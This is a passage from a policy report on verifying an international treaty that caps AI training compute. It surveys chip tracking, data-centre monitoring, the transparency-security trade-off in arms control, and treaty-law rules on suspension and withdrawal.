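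Cankaya and colleagues propose collecting the evidence from the network cables instead. They would put *network taps*, devices that copy passing data, on every line between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the inspectors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the company a copy of the signal sent to the inspectors, so it can confirm that the signal contains only hashes. If the inspectors later ask about a piece of traffic, the company must produce the original data and show that a declared workload generated it. Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other, which is an advantage because no method can yet prove that a modern chip contains nothing malicious.

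Taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, though guards, cameras and sensors would also have to make sure that the tapped cables are the only way out. These taps don't directly show what is happening inside, but Cankaya and colleagues are developing further taps for the links between chips. The design uses mostly ordinary commercial equipment, and its creators think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. They acknowledge that it still needs testing in practice.

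Electricity use provides a rougher check. With cooling and other equipment included, 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a hall that draws 10 megawatts around the clock probably contains more than the 4,000 chips its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings can also distinguish training from other work, at least if the operator is a state that wants to mislead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists both power monitoring and this kind of classification as deployable now. These positions are partly compatible, because a method that sorts the workloads of cooperative cloud customers well enough for a regulator may still fail against a government that has studied it.

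Readings like these are more useful as part of *compute accounting*. Inspectors start with all the hours that the known chips could have run, subtract the hours they have confirmed, and check whether the remainder is big enough for a violation. A data centre with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the inspectors can account for 13.9 million, the remaining half a million could perform about 9 × 10^23 operations at 50 percent utilisation. That gap is too small to matter under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but under the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 it could hide nearly a whole illegal training run every month.

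Another option is to slow the links between chips, which would make training physically impractical but have much less effect on running a finished model. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could serve users normally but contribute little to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building and its cables but not to any code, and the change would probably require only minor modifications to existing technology. A state that wanted to keep some sites for serving users could accept this much more easily than full monitoring.

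The chips could also produce some of the reports. Recent Nvidia chips support *confidential computing*, which isolates a computation from the machine's owner and produces a signed statement of which code ran. Lawfare explains the general idea: one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can be certain of the result without seeing the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks this already works at limited scale for computations that aren't very sensitive. For the most sensitive ones, states would first have to invest heavily in security.

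A chip could also report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres of the server. But this proves where a particular chip is only if nobody has extracted the secret key that identifies it. The key is hard to protect when a rival government has plenty of time to take the chip apart, and Scher and Thiergart see this as the method's main security problem.

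Inspectors on site can already confirm a register of chips. They can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Confirming a report on a training run is harder, because the Oxford initiative notes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its work without special tools. The equipment needed for this is still under development.

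### Following chips from the factory

To check whether a register is complete, inspectors need an independent count of chips. This is easier because a few companies control key steps in chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips require, that three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record each chip when it leaves the factory and follow it through testing, packaging, shipping and installation in a declared data centre. They could then classify every chip as registered, in transit, destroyed or missing.

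Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work well for newly produced chips, because factories for frontier chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. If an inspected factory refused to cooperate, states could stop its output. However, Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the companies involved would all have a say in whether such inspections could take place, and getting their agreement may be a bigger obstacle than the technology.

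Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips too, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". This figure is a judgement, and elsewhere they give the range as hundreds of thousands to millions. Some of these chips may have been smuggled, but the figures don't show how many.

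Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. Epoch had identified the facilities that housed about 15 percent of the chips, or roughly 3 million. It had looked only at large sites, so a government with access to company records could locate many more.

The count would have to be very precise to rule out a training run of 10^26 operations. At 50 percent utilisation, a state could complete one in 90 days with about 26,000 H100s, which would be 0.13 percent of the world's AI chips if those chips were on average as capable as an H100. Roughly a million chips are unaccounted for, nearly 40 times the number needed. A run of 10^24 operations in the same period would need only 260 H100s, so no realistic inventory could rule it out.

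This is a reason to start counting chips early. If every new chip goes into the register from some date onwards, the hidden stock can't grow, and the chips in it age and break down. Shavit expected unmonitored older chips to matter less and less for this reason, though better training methods counteract this by letting the same chips train more capable models.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this works reliably for sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need more cooling equipment than ordinary commercial buildings usually have. Smaller sites look increasingly like other buildings. The table combines their findings with the time each site would need to complete a training run at 50 percent utilisation.

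| Chips at the site (H100-equivalents) | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant; difficult to conceal | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Distinctive cooling plant; mostly detectable | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling much like that of other buildings | 23 days | 6 years |
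| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 8 months | 64 years |

Satellites are a serious check on a high compute cap but a poor one on a low cap. A site too small for them to pick out would need most of a year or longer to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP by itself, but only days or weeks to exceed a cap of 10^24.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single piece of open research, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. It is also based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult.

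Electricity records also become less useful for identifying data centres below about the same size. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary commercial customers also have loads of about that size.

If satellite images or electricity records made a building look suspicious, inspectors would have to go inside. A *challenge inspection* lets one party request such a visit at short notice, and six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of it. The best-known version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member request an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse and gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the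 country. The convention's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because a search that finds nothing embarrasses the state that demanded it.

For AI, a challenge inspection would be much better at finding chips than at finding out what they had been used for. An operator can't clear 10,000 H100s out of a hall overnight, but can switch them to a different task immediately. This hardly matters under the MIRI draft, since an unlisted hall is already a violation. But if a treaty limited only training runs, inspectors might find the hall and still be unable to show a violation.

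A state could also refuse to let the inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal itself a violation, so that B would not have to prove what the site contained.

People who build, supply or work at a secret site may reveal it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes whistleblower protection among its verification mechanisms, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use. Their effect is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. By the sampling formula, if 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it drops to 18 percent. In a country where informants face prison, the individual chance may be far below 1 percent, and the decisions wouldn't be independent because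 everyone would fear the same punishment.

Small sites thus escape whistleblowers for much the same reason they escape satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the thresholds fall, enforcement will fail first at finding hidden chips, not at monitoring known ones.

### Training spread over many places

A common objection to these methods is that a state could avoid large data centres by training one model across many small sites, which would make it pointless to look for big buildings. Scher and Thiergart accept much of this. They think advances in distributed training could let data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on a large run, and that a state with something to hide would be the most likely to train this way.

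Their reply is to track chips instead of buildings. A network of small sites still needs thousands of specialised chips, which all come from the same few factories. If inspectors know where every chip went, it doesn't matter how the owners arranged them. This is convincing for chips that will be made under a treaty, but less so for the million or so already missing from the count.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that the objection is right. They suppose that developers can train across scattered data centres with almost no loss of efficiency, that training methods improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for work they must keep secret. They still conclude that states could verify rules on computing in data centres after enough preparation, but the rules and the monitoring equipment would have to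 cover small data centres as well as large ones. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ranges, that could mean thousands or tens of thousands of sites instead of a few hundred.

These checks don't cover ordinary computers. Shavit conceded that, because of older chips and consumer hardware, his system couldn't reliably detect training runs below a minimum size. He also thought that monitoring people's own machines would be unacceptable. That minimum is the strongest reason to doubt that anyone could verify a very low cap. Verifying a cap well above it would be expensive and would have to start with a good count of chips, but the detection limit doesn't prove that it would be impossible.

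### What is ready, and what is not

The technical studies broadly agree. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that physical inspections could begin immediately but that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. They also thought that access could often replace technology. A state willing to give up secrecy could prove a great deal with very little new equipment by letting inspectors live at its data centres and read its code. They thought engineers could design and test one of the faster technical options, a secure processor attached to existing AI chips, in less than two years.

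Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They believe that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others. The last three depend on people and could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but their combined effectiveness is the hardest to estimate. They think the technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research progresses substantially, and they don't say when that will be.

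Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, though in places they write "a few years". Their scheme needs special monitoring hardware in the data centres and at least one computing facility that both sides have checked and trust. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed two of the methods a treaty would need most, on-chip counting of operations and cryptographic proof of training, in the research stage.

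The most recent assessment is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. It groups the methods into three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and describes them as complementary. Shih and colleagues are cautious, even though they wrote the paper to support talks between the two governments. They find that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry.

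Cankaya aims to move faster, with a system that operators could add to existing data centres in weeks or months. He wants it to use parts that manufacturers already sell and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. These are design goals rather than forecasts, and they come from a draft that asks experts to find its mistakes.

Some of the engineering began in 2026. According to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with reruns on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to prove that a chip's memory has been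 wiped.

A second project focuses on attacking such systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test site where an independent team at the host institute tries to defeat the monitoring. The team writes its own test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance, and the results will be published even if they are embarrassing. Independent testing is the right approach because a rival government won't accept a developer's assurance that its own system is secure. The first version monitors two servers with eight H100s each. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would have more than 6,000 times as many chips.

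## What reporting gives away

A government may refuse an effective check because it would also reveal other information. A report detailed enough to convince a rival that a state is keeping its promises may also help that rival compete with the state, steal from it or attack it. Political scientists call this the *transparency–security trade-off*.

### A model of the trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though doing so could save them much of their military spending. States spent $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. The usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look anywhere. Something must therefore stop states from doing so.

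In the model, State A can arm itself and State B watches. In each round, B either offers a division of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly step such as attacking or building up its own arms. A decides whether to open itself to monitoring, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm. Arming costs money and may fail. B always learns of a successful attempt but detects a failed one only some of the time, more often when A is open. The crucial premise is that A's openness may also improve B's prospects in a war or an arms race.

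Suppose peace is worth 100 units to the two states together and an arms race would leave each with 45. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore the model's small discount for later rounds.) A would get 85 if it armed successfully. An attempt uses up 1 unit and succeeds one time in ten, so A gains 0.1 × (85 − 45) − 1 = 3 units on average. A deal saves the 10 units that the race would waste, and B can offer them to A as a reward for complying. If B learns nothing else from monitoring, the threat of losing that reward deters A as long as B discovers cheating at least 30 percent of the time. B always discovers successful arming, so the *transparency requirement* is that it detect about 22 percent of failed attempts.

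The *security requirement* concerns B's temptation to exploit what it sees:

value to B of exploiting what it has seen + value to A of closing up and arming ≤ total value of peace

A can always expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 45 − 1 = 48 units. If inspections raise B's prospects in a race from 45 to 50 units, the two sides' alternatives to the deal total 98, so some division of the 100 units gives each side more than it would get by breaking the deal. If inspections raise B's prospects to 60, the total is 108, and under any division at least one side would do better by breaking the deal.

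When B's own satellites and spies can't deter A from cheating, an agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring would deter A without showing B too much. If monitoring reveals nothing except cheating, an agreement is always possible in the model, and the monitoring never has to be perfect.

The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places. It is also worse when a state keeps other secrets at the same sites.

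### The evidence from arms control

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that nearly all the obstructed visits were to places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the agency that guarded him. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. They could make the same mistake about a state that turned inspectors away from a military data centre.

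Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, which took years to build. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspections can therefore be dangerous for a state that has less than others think.

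The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this plan, but judged that the plan would still reveal enough.

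These cases are good evidence that the trade-off exists, but weaker evidence of how often it decides the outcome, because Coe and Vaynman chose them. The arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of world military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show what share of the races the trade-off caused. Domestic politics also matters. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can lead states that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

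### What a rival would learn about AI

In AI, commercial and military secrets overlap. Copying a training method from a company's files would directly improve B's position in an AI race, so the security requirement should cover theft as well as bombing.

*Site coordinates* reveal little about the largest data centres, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably know where these are already. A full register would add smaller and military sites, and their coordinates could help an attacker target them. The MIRI draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. One reason its commentary gives for gathering chips in declared facilities is that they would be easier to disable there. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at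 Fordow, which Iran had declared and inspectors had visited. Western agencies had found Fordow before Iran declared it, but a government asked to list its data centres would probably still think of the bombing.

*Chip counts* are less sensitive for companies, which often boast about their clusters. A government might worry more, since a low count would expose a weakness, as inspections would have done for Britain. American investigators could also use the serial numbers in China's register to find out which distributors had supplied smuggled chips.

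The *size and date of a training run* are mainly useful to a rival before the run ends. The rival can work out roughly when an announced run will finish, and could time a competing release or a cyberattack accordingly. Afterwards the size matters less, because outsiders estimate the compute behind many published models, though not always with confidence.

*Code and data* are much more sensitive. The code contains the developer's methods, and the data shows what the developer collected and how it was filtered. The data may also include medical records, banking details or classified material.

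A *checkpoint* is the worst thing to leak, because anyone who copies it can run the model without training it. Copying a trillion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit link takes about 27 minutes, while training it with 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours.

The United States would probably lose more than China from disclosures of this kind, because its best models are ahead. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to Congress, Chan (2026) said that the best Chinese models trail American ones by several months or more.

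### The MIRI draft under this test

The MIRI draft has several protections for code and data. States would log what the technical body's staff opened and would guard against copying. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of the building. On a challenge inspection, inspectors would pass on only what was relevant to the agreement.

The technical body's duty to pass everything unfiltered to the United States and China undoes much of this. Read literally, the duty covers checkpoints, so the body would have to give an American company's model to China and a Chinese company's model to the United States. That conflicts with the rule that other states get a model only if its owner agrees. Scher and colleagues presumably meant the consent rule to take priority for models, but they don't state this in the draft, and neither rule clearly protects code. A final text should exclude code,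 training data and parameters from what the body must share.

The American and Chinese inspectors who approve each run would still see its methods, and they could remember a clever technique even with a ban on removing storage devices.

The draft's other rules do make the secrets less valuable. Reported runs must use approved methods, so their code should contain few surprises. A permitted checkpoint would normally take at most 10^24 FLOP to produce, a hundredth of the computation in the example above. A treaty with a cap of 10^26 FLOP would need less intrusive checks, but any code or checkpoint inspectors saw would be worth far more to a thief.

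### Ways to reveal less

States could report *aggregate figures*, such as national computing capacity, instead of listing every site. This hides targets but makes errors harder to find. Suppose state A declares 2 million H100-equivalents and state B's estimate is uncertain by 10 percent. That 10 percent is 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days at 50 percent utilisation. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare national totals for certain chemicals, but they also declare individual plants, so inspectors can compare the two.

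In a *confidential exchange*, only the parties see the details. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged site coordinates and diagrams through a classified agreement, and its successor New START also restricted what either side could publish. Confidentiality keeps information from terrorists and commercial competitors, but not from the rival government, which is usually the main worry. It also reduces the chance that someone outside government will notice a false report, because an engineer who works at a secret data centre can't tell that it is missing from a list she has never seen.

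*Managed access* lets inspectors into a site while the host hides what it considers irrelevant. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to a violation. In the convention's first 25 years, its members used these procedures only in exercises.

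The host may also log off its computers. That hardly matters when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but it would defeat most inspections of a training run. Rules for AI inspections would have to require the host to keep the machines running. The host could cover screens and network equipment while inspectors counted chips and opened racks of their choice. Inspectors could confirm the hardware this way, but to learn how it was used, they would have to rely on the host's explanation or on a device that reported a single agreed fact, like the INF sensor.

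A *neutral facility* could examine code and checkpoints and tell the parties only whether they complied. This avoids the trade-off in principle, but Coe and Vaynman note that a state may fear that the third party will conceal evidence of cheating or that its rival's spies will get in. A facility holding both countries' best models would be an obvious target. Alternatively, the files could stay with their owner. The International Atomic Energy Agency already lets states keep especially sensitive design documents on their own premises for inspectors to read there. But the owner then controls the files between visits and could alter them.

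*Sealed records* are another option. A would file a detailed, encrypted report on each site and its training runs, with a hash to reveal any later changes. The key would be split between A and the treaty body, so neither could open the report alone. Agreed triggers, such as the discovery of an unlisted data centre, would require both to open the relevant pages. Most of A's secrets would stay sealed unless a trigger occurred.

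Until then, B wouldn't know whether the report was true or even whether it contained anything. The parties could reduce this problem by opening a few reports at random. If A files 500 site reports and 10 percent are false, opening ten would have about a 65 percent chance of exposing at least one false report, provided that inspectors can recognise one when they read it. A could also refuse to hand over its part of the key. B would learn something from the refusal, but not what was in the report. If the MIRI draft's Executive Council had to approve each opening, A wouldn't need to refuse, because the United States and China could each veto it.

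### A decisive obstacle, or a shrinking cost

On a pessimistic reading, AI has the features that make the trade-off severe. An operator can quickly switch chips between civilian and military work, and the machines that hold evidence of a violation also hold the secrets. The two governments also distrust each other. The Asia Society considers any discussion of AI safety between them vulnerable to concerns about access, security and relative advantage. B may then need to see A's code before it believes A, but A can't safely show it.

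On an optimistic reading, negotiators can limit what reporting gives away by choosing what to ask for. A register of large civilian data centres and a list of the sizes of training runs would reveal much less than the MIRI draft's reports, and a competent intelligence service would already know much of it. Shih and colleagues look at how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can check, which should also limit what a state has to show. Dong goes further in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, and writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's parameters or data.

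That is true of some computations, but nobody has yet shown that it works for a whole frontier training run. Baker and colleagues also caution that careless verification could compromise sensitive information.

The optimistic reading is more convincing for a high cap, where the sites that matter are large and the reports can stay short. Secrecy would still make it hard to prove how A had used its declared chips, but that is a poor reason to have no register. For a cap as low as the MIRI draft's, the pessimistic reading seems right for now, because inspectors would have to examine many small training runs and their code, and the tools that might let them do this without learning the code are not ready.

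## Suspension, withdrawal and countermeasures in treaty law

Suppose States A and B have signed the treaty sketched at the start, which sets a cap of 10^26 FLOP, requires notice of runs above 10^25 FLOP and provides for inspections. Each state must also file its chip register every March and September. Two years later, in January, A's president announces that A is "suspending the limits". The phrase could describe at least six different acts, and whether A must still file its register in March depends on what A has legally done.

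### Which rules apply

Most of the rules on pausing or leaving a treaty are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in January 1980. Britain's foreign ministry published the English text that year (FCDO, 1980). The convention had 118 parties by February 2026, according to its Wikipedia entry. China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have joined. The United States signed in 1970 but never ratified it, and France and India are not parties either.

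*Customary law*, not the convention itself, would therefore govern an AI treaty between the United States and China. Customary rules bind states because states generally follow them and believe that the law requires it. The US government accepts many of the convention's rules as custom. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that Articles 60 to 62, which include the rules on breach and changed circumstances, are custom in many respects. The status of Article 44, on separating one part of a treaty from the rest, is less settled.

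The main text on countermeasures is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, but courts and governments rely on them heavily.

### Six acts behind one phrase

In an *agreed relaxation*, the parties raise the limit together. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to test models for dangerous abilities, and A and B then sign a protocol that raises the cap to 10^27 FLOP. Under Articles 39, 54 and 57, the parties can amend, end or suspend a treaty at any time if they all agree. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) plans for relaxation from the start with a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions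 by then, they would either extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Two members of a multilateral treaty can also suspend provisions just between themselves under Article 58. They must notify the other members, and the suspension must not affect the others' rights or conflict with the treaty's purpose. Suspending a cap meant to protect everyone from dangerous AI would probably fail that test.

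An *escape clause* lets a party exceed the limit in stated circumstances. A party that uses the clause properly is still complying with the treaty. Suppose State C, which never joined the treaty, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. State A then notifies State B and uses an escape clause that allows it to match C's run. The 1936 London Naval Treaty had such clauses for warships.

If inspectors find an unlisted hall in A where 50,000 H100s have trained a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, B might suspend the cap between the two countries. This is *suspension for breach*, which Article 60 allows after a *material breach*, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured party can suspend on its own. In a larger one, the other parties can suspend by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially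 affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can also suspend for itself if the breach radically changes every party's position. That last rule seems to suit a training cap, since one huge secret run could cancel out the other parties' restraint.

B might hesitate to use Article 60, though, because a suspension releases both sides. A would no longer owe B compliance with the cap it had cheated on.

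A *countermeasure* leaves the treaty's duties in force. If state A turns inspectors away from two data centres and does not answer state B's demand for access, B can withhold its own register from A until the inspectors are allowed in. Withholding the register would normally be a breach, but the law excuses it as temporary pressure on A to comply. The United States described its decision to stop sending Russia data under New START in 2023 as a countermeasure.

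*Plain non-performance* is failing to perform a treaty obligation without a valid legal ground. For example, A's government lets the country's largest AI company train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A may call this a suspension, but the word has no legal effect by itself. Russia's 2023 "suspension" of New START is another example if Kimball is right that the treaty didn't allow it (*Putin’s Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START*, 2023).

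*Withdrawal* is permanent. For example, State A might give four months' notice, citing State C's new data centres, and then cease to be a party. Finke recommends four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long to construct. This is fairly short, since only about 28 percent of the 86 agreements in a study he cites had shorter notice periods. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In either case, the withdrawing party must give at least twelve months' notice.

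The length of the notice period determines how many registers a withdrawing party must still file. With four months' notice, A could give notice on 1 April and leave on 1 August without filing any. Two registers would fall due during a twelve-month notice period.

A state with no clause to use and no breach to cite may try to invoke Article 62, on a *fundamental change of circumstances*. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must be unforeseen and must radically transform their remaining obligations. A state can't rely on a change that it caused by its own breach. Finke says it is hard to predict which AI cases would qualify, but he thinks one likely case is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. However, Finke and others who write about AI treaties already discuss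 this danger, so a government would struggle to claim that it was unforeseen. Faster progress in AI would be an even weaker ground for invoking the article.

A state that relies on Article 60 or 62 must follow Article 65, which requires it to notify the other parties, give its reasons and wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. In three months, 100,000 H100-equivalents at 50 percent utilisation could perform nearly 4 × 10^26 operations, so a government reacting to a rival's secret training run would almost certainly plead urgency. If another party objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement. If they don't reach one within twelve months, the convention lets either side start conciliation, but China rejected that procedure when it joined. These exact periods may not bind states outside the convention.

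The table gives the default position on A's and B's reports, which the treaty's own text can change.

| Act | Main legal basis | What happens to reports |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed relaxation | Consent of all parties | They continue unless the parties change them too |
| Escape clause | The clause itself | They continue if the clause covers only the cap |
| Suspension for breach | Article 60 | The innocent side may suspend them or leave them in force |
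| Countermeasure | Customary law | They remain due, but the injured state may withhold its own for a time |
| Plain non-performance | None | They remain due, and stopping them is a further breach |
| Withdrawal | Exit clause, or Articles 54 and 56 | They continue until the notice ends, then stop |

### The argument that reports survive

The hard case is a suspension when the treaty has no clear rule on reports. The legal argument that A must still file its register has four premises:

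1. The treaty, or Article 44, allows A to suspend the cap alone.
2. The parties can apply the reporting articles without the cap.
3. The cap was not an essential basis of the other party's consent to the treaty as a whole.
4. It would not be unjust to make the parties continue with the rest of the treaty.

For the third premise, the test in the FCDO text is whether B would have accepted the rest of the treaty without the clauses that a state wants to drop. Readers can easily reverse this test and ask whether reporting was essential to the parties' consent to the cap.

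The argument works much better for some treaties than for others, as two versions of the agreement between A and B illustrate. In the *verification treaty*, reports exist only to check the cap. The preamble states no other aim, and the reporting article covers "information needed to verify compliance with Article 1". The *register treaty* has a second stated aim, which is for each side to know the other's computing capacity so that neither misjudges the other. Its reporting articles also took effect a year before the cap.

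The first premise fails more often than one might expect. Suppose both versions have a clause that reads "a party may suspend this treaty in a national emergency". Under Article 44, a party using this clause must suspend the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. If A did so, its register would not be due in March under either version, however useful B finds it.

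The whole-treaty rule also applies by default to grounds in the convention itself, such as changed circumstances. But if the ground relates only to particular clauses and the other three conditions hold, A may suspend only those clauses. It couldn't use C's enormous training run as a reason to stop declaring its own chips.

After a breach, Article 60 allows suspension "in whole or in part", and Article 44 exempts such suspension from these tests. If A cheats, B can suspend the cap and keep both countries' reporting duties in force.

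The second premise fits the register treaty well. A can count its chips whether or not there is a cap, and it can announce runs above 10^25 FLOP because the treaty states that number. (A threshold of "one tenth of the cap in force" would disappear with the cap.) The premise is harder to apply to the verification treaty, because once nobody has to comply with Article 1, no information is needed to verify compliance with it, and the reporting duty may then require nothing.

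Most disputes would probably be about the third premise. The convention also uses the phrase "essential basis" in its rule on mistakes. In its 1966 commentary on that rule, the International Law Commission cited a case in which an international court held that a mistake about something that wasn't a condition of the agreement didn't invalidate a state's consent. By that standard, the cap in the verification treaty is plainly an essential basis. B signed to stop A's largest training runs, and it is hard to believe B would have opened its data centres to inspectors for anything less.

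Under the register treaty, B exchanged reports with A for a year before any cap existed, which suggests that both sides thought the reports worth having. This isn't conclusive, because a treaty can have two essential bases, and B could say that it accepted the early reports only because the cap was coming. Negotiating records would help settle the point, as would evidence that any state had joined the reporting articles alone.

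Much also depends on who wants the reports to stop. If A wants to drop both the cap and the reports, it has to argue that B would never have signed without the cap, even though B insists that it would have. B's claim doesn't settle the question, but it puts A in an awkward position. If A wants to drop the cap but keep receiving B's register, B can answer that the cap was the only reason it signed, and A must then suspend everything or nothing. If both sides want to continue reporting, they can agree to do so.

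The fourth premise depends on what the reports contain. If both countries are free of the cap and both declare their chips, the burden is roughly equal. But reports that include training code would then expose the methods behind the most powerful models a country can build, whereas under a cap they expose the methods behind models of limited size. The verification treaty is more likely to require such reports, because B needs strong evidence that A stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A treaty meant only to keep both sides informed needs only chip counts and the dates and sizes of runs.

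The argument therefore fails for the verification treaty. It can succeed for the register treaty only if A's right of suspension doesn't cover the whole treaty.

### The case for a single bargain

Many governments would object to treating a treaty's limits and its verification provisions separately, because they see the two as one bargain. On their reading, B gave up some of its secrecy in return for A giving up its largest training runs, so if A resumes those runs, B should be able to restore its secrecy.

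Article 44 gives this reading considerable support, because its default rule protects a state from having to perform part of a deal that it accepted only as a whole. Coe and Vaynman's model also supports it, because a state that is still monitored after the limits end faces the danger of monitoring without the savings that made it worth accepting.

If a treaty doesn't say whether reporting continues once the cap no longer applies, the single-bargain reading, under which the reporting duty lapses with the cap, is probably the stronger one. The usual reply is that B then needs A's reports more than ever. That is right as a matter of policy, but the legal question is what the parties agreed to, and a duty doesn't survive just because it has become more useful.

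The argument that reports are inseparable from the cap can also be used against the state that makes it. If they are inseparable, the reports are very likely essential to the treaty's purpose, and a serious failure to file them is a material breach. B could then respond to A's missing register by suspending the cap. A can't easily dismiss its late reports as paperwork if it has argued that they are vital to justify stopping them.

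### Withholding reports as a countermeasure

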